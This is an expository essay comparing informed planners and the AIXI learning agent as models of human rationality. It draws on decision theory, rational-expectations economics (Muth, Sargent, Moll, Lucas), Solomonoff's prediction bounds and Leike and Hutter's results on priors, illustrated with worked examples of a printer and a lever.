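# Learning Agents and Perfectly Informed Planners as Models of Human Rationality

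## The two idealised agents and what they are asked to model

Rational choice theory describes how an agent with certain aims should act, given what it believes. Economists use it to predict how markets behave, and philosophers and psychologists use it to judge how well people choose. Most of this work relies on idealised agents, of which there are two main kinds. An informed planner already knows how its surroundings respond to its actions, so it only has to find the best plan. A learner doesn't know this at first and has to act while it finds out. The most general learner yet defined is AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Both kinds of agent are clearly unlike real people, and whether either is still a good model of human rationality depends on what the model is for.

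A woman in her first week at a print shop runs an old press and picks a high or low speed for each job. We can assume she knows how often the press jams at each speed and what a jam costs her, so choosing a speed is a calculation. Or we can assume she has heard that the press is old and has run similar machines elsewhere, but can only find out about this one by running it. Each jam then costs her money but also teaches her something about the press. These two descriptions can lead to different forecasts of which speeds she will choose.

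### The loop between agent and environment

Both descriptions fit into one framework. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides the world into an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions, which for the printer means the press, the paper, the foreman and the customers. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number for how good the result is. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The printer's policy therefore covers a morning with three jams and a complaint as well as one when nothing goes wrong.

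The agent aims to maximise the sum of its rewards over its whole life, or over some long stretch of it. Hutter uses a series of chess games to show why maximising only the next reward would be a poor aim. The agent is rewarded only when it wins a game, so it would play terribly if it looked just one move ahead.

Reward is hard to specify when the agent is a person. Hutter expects humans to supply an artificial agent's rewards, but nobody gives the printer a numerical reward after each job, and her pay is only a proxy for what she cares about. Decision theorists address this by using a person's choices to infer what she values. Buchak's *Decision Theory* recounts that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, those preferences determine a utility scale, which assigns each outcome a number for how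 much she values it. She need not know the scale through introspection. The printer example assumes that utility can be measured in pounds.

Since the press is unreliable, she can only choose between gambles. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible rewards, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a job at high speed pays £20 if the press does not jam and nothing if it does, while low speed never jams and pays £16. If the press jams once in twenty fast runs, high speed has an expected value of £19 and she should use it. If it jams once in four, high speed has an expected value of £15 and she should use low speed. The calculation is easy once she has the probability of a jam, and the two idealised agents differ in where they get that probability.

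### Priors and Bayes' rule

A learner does not know the probability of a jam, so it works with hypotheses. Suppose the printer considers two: the press is sound and jams on one fast run in twenty, or it is worn and jams on one in four. Before using the press, she gives each hypothesis a weight of one half, and these weights are her prior. Averaging the hypotheses by weight gives a 15 per cent probability of a jam. This average is called a mixture. Under the mixture, high speed is worth £17, so she starts fast.

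Suppose the press jams. She updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's old weight by the probability it gave to the outcome, then dividing by the probability the mixture gave to that outcome. "Worn" gave the jam a probability of 25 per cent and the mixture gave it 15, so the weight of "worn" rises from one half to five sixths. Her probability of another jam is nearly 22 per cent, high speed is worth about £15.67, and if she thinks only of the next job, she slows down. Had the first run gone smoothly, the weight of "worn" would have dropped to about 44 per cent and she would have carried on as before.

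*AIXIjs*, Aslanides's online guide to AIXI and its relatives, requires every hypothesis to start with a weight strictly between zero and one. The update rule multiplies each weight, so a weight of zero stays at zero, and a learner that began by ruling out the truth could never come to believe it. An agent that gave the true hypothesis a weight of one from the start would have nothing to learn about the press, and would be an informed planner.

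### The informed planner and AIXI

The informed planner knows the true probabilities with which its environment responds and chooses the best policy for them. Hutter calls it AIμ, where μ stands for those probabilities, and Aslanides calls it the "informed agent". To decide, it looks ahead through everything that might happen, in the order the steps would come, averaging over the environment's possible responses and picking its own best action at each step. Dynamic programming is a way of organising that search. The planner knows that a sound press jams once in twenty fast runs, but not which runs will jam. It therefore still watches what happens and adjusts, for instance if a jam leaves the rollers hot and makes the next run riskier. But it already knows what sort of press it has, so a jam never changes its belief about that.

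Economists have often assumed that agents know more and can do more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the "economic man" of the textbooks as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve the resulting optimisation problem. The planner with known probabilities is easier to defend, and modern economics comes close to it with rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts use the true probabilities generated by the economy they live in.

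AIXI has no such knowledge. It starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones, meaning those with shorter programs. It updates these weights on experience by Bayes' rule, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens it to an ideal scientist who narrows down the candidate worlds as data come in, and describes it as starting without any knowledge of its environment. This is true in that AIXI rules out no computable environment at the start, but its initial weights already favour simpler environments, and different initial weights would make a different agent. No computer, however fast, can run AIXI exactly.

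The two agents come from the same theory rather than from rival theories of planning and learning. Hutter first defines AIμ, which he says is nothing new, since it is ordinary sequential decision theory in another notation. He then replaces the true probabilities μ with a mixture, written as the Greek letter xi, to get AIξ, or AIXI. (Aslanides uses AIξ for a Bayesian learner with any list of hypotheses and keeps "AIXI" for the one whose list contains every computable environment.) Nothing else changes, so AIXI plans just as far ahead as AIμ and is designed to maximise the same rewards.

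The comparison is unusually clean because the two agents differ only in what they know, so any difference in their behaviour comes from that. They share their other idealisations. Neither gets tired, and thinking takes neither of them any effort. When people depart from both agents because of fatigue or the effort of thinking, choosing between the planner and the learner will not explain the difference. Bounded rationality is the study of rational choice with limited information, memory and computation.

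### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the line between these two situations a century ago. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he observed that the theory of perfect competition assumes "practical omniscience" on the part of everyone in the market. He found, however, that the theory can do without foresight of particular events. Champagne makers cannot tell which bottles will burst, but they know roughly what fraction will, so they treat the breakage as a fixed cost. Knight wrote that a measurable risk like this is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He kept the word "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from records, as with fires in buildings.

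Uncertainty, in Knight's strict sense, exists when nobody knows the probabilities. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can put figures on some of the factors, but the decision is so unlike any other that he has no group of similar cases from which to calculate a success rate. He has to rely on an estimate, and he also has some sense of how far to trust it. Knight insisted that these are separate judgements and that action depends as much on the second as on the first.

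The informed planner faces only risk. The learner is harder to classify. A Bayesian learner can always assign a probability, because its mixture supplies one, so when it chooses it behaves as though it faced risk. Knight partly conceded this point. He imagined two men betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One knows that the urn holds three red balls for every black one, and the other knows only that it holds both colours. Knight admitted that the second man would have to bet as if the chances were even. He held that in a single isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct.

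The difference shows up when the case repeats. Suppose a second printer knows from long records that her press jams in exactly 15 per cent of fast runs, with each run independent of the last. On the first job, both printers put the chance of a jam at 15 per cent and choose high speed. Then both presses jam. The second printer already knew her machine's jam rate, so she runs the next job fast. The first raises her estimate of the chance of a jam enough that, looking only at the next job, she slows down. To tell whether a person is better described as a planner or a learner, we therefore need to look at how her choices change with experience, since one choice reveals very little.

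Decision theory covers both situations. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the probabilities are given as part of the problem. Buchak also discusses the version that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, whose standard example is a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette when it may be rotten. Savage proved that if the cook's preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, they reveal both her own probability that the egg is bad and her utilities. But the axioms allow her to start with almost any opinion about the egg. AIXI is stricter because a rule about simplicity fixes its initial weights, and many of the arguments for and against it as a model of people depend on that rule.

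### Three jobs for a model

"Model of human rationality" can mean at least three things: a model that predicts what people will do, one that explains why their behaviour has the form it has, or one that sets a standard for judging them. Writers classify these aims differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, groups prediction and explanation as "descriptive" aims and separates the standard from "prescriptive" advice on how to meet it. In its arithmetic example, Peano's axioms set the standard for a correct sum, but they don't describe how people add up a bill, and on their own they are not much use as advice to seven-year-olds learning to add.

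Prediction also needs to be separated from explanation, because a model can predict behaviour correctly for the wrong reason. The economist Milton Friedman defended models on which people act "as if" they maximised utility, and he judged such models by whether their forecasts came true. Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", wanted to know how people actually reach their decisions. The printer, for example, slows down after a jam because the jam is evidence about the press. A model of her as an informed planner could produce the same behaviour by assuming that jams come in clusters and that she always knew this. Over a week the two models might forecast equally well, but only one would be right about why she slows down. Their predictions would differ if someone gave her a brand-new press with a certificate of its jam rate. The learner would stop reacting to single jams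 if it trusted the certificate, while the planner would go on reacting for as long as it believed that jams cluster.

Predicting people's choices can also conflict with setting a standard for them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the same options were described as 400 deaths for certain or a one-in-three chance of no deaths and a two-in-three chance of 600, most took the gamble. A theory that treats the two descriptions as the same problem sets a clear standard but predicts the choices wrongly. If it treats them as different problems instead, it can predict the choices correctly, but it is then hard to see on what grounds it could criticise anyone.

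The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez concluded from cases like this, in a 2009 book, that no version of decision theory can do all three jobs of guiding action, assessing it, and predicting and explaining it. He also argued that because the jobs depend on one another, no version can do even one of them properly. Buchak (2009), in her review *Decision Theory and Rationality*, accepts most of the first claim but doubts the second. She argues that the person who assesses a choice often has facts that the person choosing lacked, so a theory may be fit for judging decisions even if the decision-maker could not have used it. That seems right, and it allows for an agent that does one job well and another badly. It also gives us reason to doubt that a more lifelike agent will be better at every job. Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, argues that making the theory more realistic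 in one respect may well make it less realistic in another.

So the informed planner and AIXI each need to be judged separately on each modelling task, and the verdicts may differ. Suppose the printer's press was sound and her first jam was bad luck. Slowing down loses her £3 a job on average, which is a mistake by the planner's standard but the correct choice by the standard of a learner with her prior and only one more job to run. Whichever standard is the right one to hold her to, the learner would have been the better model for predicting her speed on the next job.

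## The planner that already knows its environment

An informed planner can work out its whole policy before it acts, using backward induction. It lists the possible outcomes of each action and their true probabilities, then starts with the last decision, where it has no future to consider. Once it knows what each possible state is worth at that step, it can choose at the step before, and so on back to the present.

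The printer knows from long records that her press jams in 15 per cent of fast runs. In this version of the example, a jam also leaves the rollers hot for the next job. With hot rollers, half of slow runs and three-quarters of fast runs jam. As before, a clean fast run pays £20, a clean slow run pays £16 and a jam pays nothing. She has two jobs left today and the rollers are cool.

She works out the second job first. If the rollers are still cool by then, high speed is worth £17 and low speed £16, so she will run fast. If they are hot, high speed is worth £5 and low speed £8, so she will run slowly. For the first job, running fast earns £17 on average and leaves an 85 per cent chance of a second job worth £17 and a 15 per cent chance of one worth £8, for a total of £32.65. Running slowly earns £16 and keeps the rollers cool, for a total of £33. She should therefore run the first job slowly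 and the second one fast. If she looked only one job ahead, she would run the first job fast and earn 35p less on average.

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts this reasoning in general form:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, which for the printer means the number of jobs left and whether the rollers are hot. V(s) is the value of that state if she chooses well from then on. r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward from action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the true probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over every state that might come next. The factor β reduces the weight of later rewards, and it equals one here because the printer cares equally about both jobs. With two jobs left and cool rollers, V(s) is £33.

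The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a second jam in a row bent the printer's rollers, the state would also have to include whether the last run had jammed. Hutter's planner, AIμ, is general, so a short summary of the past may not be enough, and it uses the whole history as the state.

A weaker kind of planner knows the dynamics but cannot see the current state. Suppose the printer cannot tell whether the rollers are hot. She still knows how often a jam heats them and how often hot rollers cause a jam, so she can estimate the probability that they are hot, update it by Bayes' rule after each run, and use it to plan. She learns only about the condition of the press, because she already knows how presses work.

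This planner differs only slightly from a learner, and the two can do exactly the same calculations. We could treat "sound" and "worn" as hidden states of a press that never changes. If the printer knew that half the presses in the trade were worn and that hers was picked at random, her prior of one half would be a true probability and she would be a planner of this weaker kind. If the one half were only her guess, she would be a learner.

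### Rational expectations

The printer's beliefs don't affect how often the press jams, but people's expectations about a market affect what happens in it. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, traces the economists' version of the informed planner to a 1961 article by John Muth about a market where producers have to decide how much to supply before they know the price.

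Suppose that when farmers expect wheat to sell for £80 a tonne, they plant so much that the price averages £50, and when they expect £40, they plant so little that it averages £70. The price averages what they expect only when they expect £60. Under Muth's hypothesis, they expect £60. The weather still pushes the price up or down in any given year, but their expectation is right on average.

Thomas Sargent, who did much to build macroeconomics on this idea, gives it a general form in *Expectations and Behavior*, a chapter of his book on bounded rationality. Firms that plan over many years have to forecast a whole path of prices, so their belief is a rule. The rule, H, gives the next value of some average across the industry, such as its capital stock, from the present value and random shocks. Sargent calls H the perceived law of motion. Each firm makes the best plan it can on the assumption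 that H is true, and the firms' plans together produce an actual law of motion, T(H). In a rational expectations equilibrium the two are the same:

H = T(H)

Each firm is then an informed planner in an environment made up largely of other informed planners. Its probabilities are true only because all the other firms use them too. Agents have to know the P terms in the Bellman equation, which *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (Moll and Ryzhik, 2025) calls "transition probabilities".

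Economists also use the phrase more loosely. The Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* explains it, "in an everyday, practical sense", as the assumption that people tend to take all the available information into account. A learner can do this without meeting the strict definition. The printer in her first week can take into account every jam she has seen and still have the wrong probability.

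### How much the planner has to know

Under the strict definition of rational expectations, a farmer in the model already knows the economy's probabilities, while the economist who built the model has to estimate them from limited data. Sargent criticizes the definition for this, and he calls it misleading to say, as teachers sometimes do, that rational expectations puts economists on an equal footing with the people they study.

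In *Optimal expectations and the extreme information assumptions of 'rational expectations' macromodels* (1979), Benjamin Friedman questioned whether rationality requires any such knowledge. According to Eusepi and Preston (2023), in *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning*, he started from the philosopher John Rawls's view that whether a choice is rational depends on how well someone reasons from the information he has, however incomplete. Friedman thought that economists had conflated two assumptions, that people use their information efficiently and that their information includes how the economy works, and that only the first concerns rationality. He added that a model that relies on the second should explain how people acquired the knowledge.

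Moll's more recent complaint concerns models in which households differ in wealth and income. He imagines living in one of these models and wondering whether to take out a mortgage. He would want to forecast interest rates, which depend on how much everybody saves. Rich and poor households save differently, so total saving depends on who owns what. To forecast interest rates with the true probabilities, he would have to forecast how every household's holdings will change.

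The household cares about its own wealth a, its own earning power y, and future wages and interest rates. But under rational expectations, its value function is V(a, y, G, z), where z is the productivity of the whole economy and G is the entire distribution of wealth and income across households. Mathematicians have nicknamed the resulting Bellman equation the "Monster equation". Even a simplified G might be a list of 100,000 numbers, and to predict the next G, the household also has to know how all the others decide what to save.

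A planner with the true probabilities cannot use today's prices as its state, because they leave out part of what determines tomorrow's. Two economies can have the same interest rate today but different distributions of wealth, and their rates may later differ. Moll would still let households use prices as the state. He replaces the value function with V(a, y, w, r), where w is the wage and r the interest rate, and has households plan with their own beliefs about future prices, which may be wrong.

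### Beliefs that nobody has to fit

Economists had good reasons for accepting such demanding assumptions. The first was dissatisfaction with earlier models, which often used adaptive expectations, in which people move their forecast part of the way towards the latest outcome. If someone expected inflation of 4 per cent, saw 8 per cent and closed a quarter of the gap, she would now expect 5. The economist chose the fraction to fit the data. If inflation kept rising, people in the model would guess too low year after year and never notice. With rational expectations, the forecast follows from the rest of the model, so there is no fraction to choose.

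The assumption also lets economists forecast the effects of changes that have no precedent. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, illustrated this with American football. A team has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards and usually kicks it away on the fourth, so records of its past games would predict the kick very well. If the league allowed six attempts, the records would be useless, but anyone who understood football would expect the team to stop kicking on the fourth. Sargent argued that the big forecasting models of the late 1960s failed in this way when deficits and money growth reached unprecedented levels in the 1970s. A planner recalculates its best policy under the new rules, so a model made of planners can predict the change in behavior.

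This is a bigger advantage over extrapolation than over learning. The league would announce its new rule, so a learner would stop kicking too. Planners and learners behave differently when a government changes its habits without telling anyone, or when people can't work out what an announced policy will do.

The discipline can still be useful despite the complaints about knowledge, and Sargent, who made one of them, accepts its value. Once people in a model no longer share correct beliefs, the economist has to decide what they believe and how they revise those beliefs. In *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, Sargent borrows the word "wilderness" for the range of plausible answers. Even so, Benjamin Friedman's objection holds, because an assumption that saves economists trouble may not be true of farmers.

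The rational expectations assumption that people know the true law of motion also does not determine which law is true. Sargent works through a model in which households decide how much cash to hold by forecasting prices. In one equilibrium, the price level is proportional to the money supply. In infinitely many others, prices also contain a speculative bubble that grows exponentially, and everyone's forecasts still come true.

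Moll's objection weakens this defence most. Lucas and his colleagues valued rational expectations partly because it gave them models they could compute and compare with data. Moll argues that it makes models of economies with many different households hard to compute and compare with data, leaving questions such as why financial crises happen largely out of reach. He adds that many of the behavioural alternatives would not help, because they work by distorting the rational forecast, which still has to be calculated first.

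### Practised decisions

Robert Lucas explained the planner's knowledge as the result of past learning. In a passage that Eusepi and Preston quote from *Adaptive Behavior and Economic Theory* (1986), he described economics as the study of "decision rules that are steady states of some adaptive process". These are rules that people have tried in a range of situations and no longer revise much. A printer who has run the same press for ten years knows how often it jams, even without a theory of presses. An economist can treat her as an informed planner and leave out the years she spent learning.

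For decisions like hers, this is a good reply to Sargent's complaint, since she may well know more about her press than an econometrician with six months of figures. It also offers the kind of explanation that Benjamin Friedman asked for, but that explanation now comes from the learning model. The planner model only describes the end of the learning process, if learning does in fact end there.

The defence covers only situations that people have met many times. Sargent made the same point about dynamic economics as a whole in the 1992 lectures on which his book is based. Eastern Europeans were then living under new and ill-defined rules. Economists could tell them how a market economy would work once everyone had adjusted to it, but had virtually no theory of the transition.

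Moll's home buyer also has little practice, since few people take out more than a handful of mortgages. Moll accepts Lucas's point for familiar conditions. In the 2024 version of his essay, he requires that people's beliefs about prices should be close to the truth where conditions are stable and the record of prices is long, but he allows bigger mistakes in episodes such as the Covid pandemic and the housing boom of the 2000s. Yet even a household that lived its whole life in stable conditions would learn only how interest rates usually behave, not how wealth is distributed across the economy. Lucas's argument therefore gives more support to Moll's proposed agent, which has learned to forecast prices directly, than to the full planner.

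Practice doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. In *Survey Evidence on the 'Rationality' of Interest Rate Expectations*, Benjamin Friedman (1980) studied eight years of surveys in which market participants forecast six interest rates three and six months ahead. Their forecasts were biased, and the six-month ones in particular made poor use of the information in past rates. This counts against the claim that they knew the true probabilities. It is weaker evidence that they reasoned badly, because even a good learner, forecasting as events unfolded, might have failed tests that Friedman ran with all eight years of data.

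### Prediction and the "as if" defence

Milton Friedman's test of a model is whether its forecasts come true, which doesn't require people to know anything. A market with no informed planners may still behave as if it were full of them. Leijonhufvud (1993), in *Towards a Not Too Rational Macroeconomics*, supports this possibility by arguing that ordinary people interacting in markets very often do produce "the incredibly smart result". Muth thought that competition would favour firms with rational expectations. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, replied that this depends on how costly and difficult such expectations are to form. Firms without them can survive if good forecasts cost more than they earn.

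Sargent grants that by Milton Friedman's test it doesn't matter that rational expectations leaves out how people form their beliefs. His own objection and Benjamin Friedman's therefore do little to weaken a model meant only to predict. But an economist who claims only that people act as if they knew the probabilities has not explained what they do, and has no grounds for calling them irrational when they do something else.

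Economists can check the predictions more directly than Milton Friedman's argument suggests. Curtin notes in *Inflation Expectations* that expectations, unlike utility, can be measured. If everyone knows the same true probabilities, people should give similar answers to survey questions about the economy. According to Moll, their answers vary widely. He warns that some of this variation is noise, since people who are unsure tend to report probabilities too close to 50:50. A defender of "as if" could also reply that economists want to predict prices and output, and that a model that does this accurately doesn't need to match survey answers.

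Moll helped to test that reply as a co-author of a preliminary paper, *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team simulated a standard economy in which households differ in wealth and income, and productivity rises and falls. The households know their own budgets and how their incomes tend to move, but they don't see the distribution of wealth. They base their spending on current prices, and an algorithm finds the spending rule that works best across many simulated histories of the economy. The team compared the result with a solution in which households take account of the whole distribution. From the same starting point and with the same shocks, the two economies had almost identical paths of total consumption and capital.

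This supports the "as if" defence, at least in this one economy, because the totals come out as though everyone forecast the distribution of wealth, even when no one does. But it also removes a reason for using the planner, since a model whose agents watch only prices predicts the same totals and assumes they know far less. The comparison uses no data from a real economy, so it cannot show that either model predicts well.

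Yang and colleagues do not present their households as a realistic model of how people learn. The spending rule came from 512 simulated histories, while a real household lives through only part of one. When the team used only 24 histories, the rules varied much more between training runs, especially for very wealthy households, which were rare in the simulations. Lucas's defence also fails where people have little experience. Financial crises are rare too, and they are what Moll most wants these models to explain.

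## AIXI, an agent that learns its environment

A model that uses informed planners does not explain how they came to know the true probabilities. Hutter built AIXI by replacing those probabilities with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, an early artificial intelligence researcher, published in 1964.

### Every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff wanted a list of hypotheses that would contain the truth, whatever it was, so he used all computer programs. In AIXI, each program is a complete description of an environment. Given the agent's actions, it outputs the observations and rewards that follow. One program describes a press that never jams, another describes a press that jams on every seventh fast run, and a much longer one describes a whole town with a print shop. All the programs run on a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other.

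A program's starting weight depends only on its length. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a ten-bit program starts with 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program with about one in a million. This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. One definition of the mixture in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) is therefore the output of a universal machine fed with random bits.

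Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the rule to Epicurus, who taught that we should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham, who taught that we should prefer the simplest. The weights combine these ideas, since long programs start with very little weight but none starts with zero.

Three hypotheses can stand in for the infinite list. Suppose a lever pays £1 on every pull (weight 1/2), on alternate pulls starting with the first (weight 1/4), or with an independent probability of 1/2 on each pull (weight 1/4). The agent pulls it three times and gets £1, nothing, then £1.

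| Results so far | Always pays | Alternates | Fair coin | Chance that the next pull pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| Pay | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| Pay, nothing | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| Pay, nothing, pay | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

The weights in the last row come from multiplying each starting weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to all three results. "Always pays" assigned them zero. "Alternates" assigned them a probability of one and keeps its 1/4, while the coin assigned them 1/8 and drops to 1/32. The total is 9/32, and dividing by it gives 8/9 for "alternates" and 1/9 for the coin. If the lever alternates, the fourth pull pays nothing, so only the coin hypothesis contributes to the chance of a payment, which is 1/9 times 1/2, or 1/18.

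Hutter treats a noisy environment, such as a fair coin, as a mixture of environments without noise, each a program with a fixed output. For three pulls, the coin amounts to eight programs that share its weight equally, one for each possible run of results. Only one of the eight matches the observed run, so the coin's weight falls to 1/32. AIXI learns by dropping every program whose output differs from what has happened, and the surviving programs keep their relative weights.

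### The formula

Hutter writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum includes every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

Here k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. U is the universal machine, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. "Argmax" means the action that gives the highest value.

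The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular history, given the agent's actions. That history includes everything that has already happened, so a program that doesn't reproduce the past contributes nothing. It also includes one possible future, so the sum measures how plausible that future is. The square bracket holds the total reward the agent would collect in that future.

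Each Σ further left averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the agent's best action, as in the backward induction that the printer used to plan two jobs. Bayes' rule would also divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the past, but this total is the same for every action, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best.

The lever example shows how AIXI combines planning and learning. Suppose the agent has seen pay, nothing, pay and has two turns left. On each turn it can pull the lever or take a certain 40p. With only one turn left, it would take the 40p, since a 1/18 chance of £1 is worth less than 6p. With two turns left, it should pull. The first pull will probably bring nothing, but then the weight of "alternates" rises to 16/17 and the second pull is worth about 97p. If the first pull does pay, the coin is the only hypothesis left and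 the second pull is worth 50p. On average, two pulls are worth exactly £1, while taking the certain money twice gives 80p. AIXI plans the second choice using the weights it would have after seeing the first result, so its plan allows for what it will learn.

### Solomonoff's bound on errors

Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, a forecaster who uses the mixture makes only a limited total error, however long the sequence runs. In the simplest case, a program produces a string of zeros and ones without any randomness. Leike and Hutter give the limit for this case as K wrong guesses, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the string.

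To see why, suppose that the forecaster always guesses the digit that the mixture makes more probable. Each wrong guess eliminates all the weight on that digit, which is at least half of the remaining total. The total starts at one or less, and it can't fall below 2^(−K), the weight of the true program, because that program is never eliminated. The total can therefore be halved at most K times, so the forecaster makes at most K mistakes.

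If the lever alternates, the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/4, or 2^(−2), so the forecaster can make at most two wrong guesses. She makes one, on the second pull, when the mixture gives payment a probability of 9/14.

When chance is involved, even an informed planner guesses wrong, so the error to count is the gap between the mixture's probability and the true one. If the shortest program for the true probabilities has K bits, then

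Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ K ln 2

where ξₜ and μₜ are the probabilities that the mixture and the true process give to a one at step t, after the digits seen so far. The sum runs over all time, and E averages over the sequences that the true process might generate. For a process that takes a thousand bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. The gap can therefore reach ten percentage points on no more than about 35,000 steps on average, out of infinitely many.

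This is a strong guarantee, because the forecaster needs to know only that a computer could generate the data. But the bound doesn't limit how late the errors can come. Leike and Hutter point out that it is uninformative if the shortest program has more bits than there are predictions to make. For example, it guarantees nothing to a person with 30,000 days to live who predicts a daily event whose shortest program is 50,000 bits long.

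The bound also assumes a predictor who only watches. The same digits arrive whatever she guesses, so they correct each of her mistakes. AIXI's actions affect what it sees, and Hutter could prove only a more limited result for it. As Leike and Hutter describe it, AIXI learns to predict correctly the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. A printer who always runs her press slowly will learn to judge slow runs very well but may stay wrong about fast ones.

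### A planner for its own mixture

Leike and Hutter formally define AIXI as a policy that is optimal in the mixture ξ, which makes it an informed planner whose environment is the mixture. If someone had created the world by feeding coin tosses to AIXI's own universal machine, AIXI's prior would consist of true probabilities. AIXI would then be like a printer who knows that half of all presses are worn and that she got hers at random.

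*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward when we average over all computable environments using AIXI's prior. In a particular environment, many agents may do better. A planner that already knows the environment usually will, and a learner with a prior that happens to fit it better may too.

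AIXI is ignorant of the world, but it knows its own prior and everything that follows from it. Working out the value of two pulls of a lever took several steps of arithmetic, even with only three hypotheses. AIXI does this instantly for every possible future up to the end of its life, with infinitely many hypotheses. A real printer may have a clear opinion about her press and still not see what that opinion implies for the fifth job from now. AIXI also remembers its whole history.

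The two agents therefore differ less than they seem to. Benjamin Friedman's objection about unexplained knowledge of the economy does not apply to AIXI, but the objection that nobody could do the calculations still does. Moll's household had to forecast the wealth of every other household, and AIXI would have to do this for every economy that a program could describe.

AIXI still starts out ignorant of its environment, and it cannot work out facts such as the location of a robot's charger by reasoning about its prior. Hutter compares AIXI to the young of higher animals, which need long care in a safe place. He writes that if AIXI were put in charge of a humanoid robot without a teacher, it would run out of battery.

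### The choice of universal machine

AIXI's prior depends on the lengths of programs, which vary with the universal machine that runs them. A program describing a press that jams at random may take ten bits on one machine and a thousand on another. Each universal machine therefore gives AIXI a different prior, although Hutter called AIXI a theory "without adjustable parameters" in 2003.

The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that translates them. If the interpreter has 500 bits, switching machines adds at most 500 bits to the shortest program for any sequence, and at most 500 wrong guesses to Solomonoff's limit. That many extra errors would be negligible over an infinite sequence but could be a lot over a working life, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice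 of machine may matter in practice.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection, since no theorem can limit how much the choice of machine affects it. In their first example, an agent lives for m steps and has two possible actions. They build a universal machine whose programs all begin with m extra bits, one for each step, that determine whether the two actions are swapped. These bits are equivalent to fair coin tosses, so the agent cannot tell at any step which action is which. All policies have the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal.

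The machine in this example is contrived. Its shortest program has more bits than the agent has steps to live, and someone would have to redesign the machine if the agent's lifetime grew. Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable way to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists.

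### Priors that stop an agent exploring

Leike and Hutter's other example is more damaging. It starts with any policy that a computer could carry out, however silly, and adds one hypothesis to the list. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but the agent gets zero reward forever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call a prior that puts most of its weight on this hypothesis a dogmatic prior.

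Rewards in their proof run from zero to one. They weight the punishing hypothesis against the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. Leaving the policy then has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as following the policy has an expected value above ε, AIXI sticks to it.

Suppose the printer's policy is to run every job slowly, and ε is one tenth. She is then ten-elevenths sure that a single fast run would wreck the press and end her earnings for good. A press can earn at most £20 a job, so leaving the policy would be worth at most an eleventh of that on average, or about £1.82. Slow running earns her £16 a job, so she keeps to it. Both hypotheses predict the same results from slow running, so her weights never change, and after fifty years she is still ten-elevenths sure that a fast run would wreck the press.

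She reasons correctly as a Bayesian, giving some weight to every possibility, updating perfectly and planning perfectly. She fails to learn only because her prior leads her to avoid the evidence that would change it. Leike and Hutter also describe AIXI predicting binary digits, with a reward of one for each correct prediction. With the wrong dogmatic prior, it keeps getting only a third right, while random guessing would get half. It escapes if it cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the future then doesn't affect its choices.

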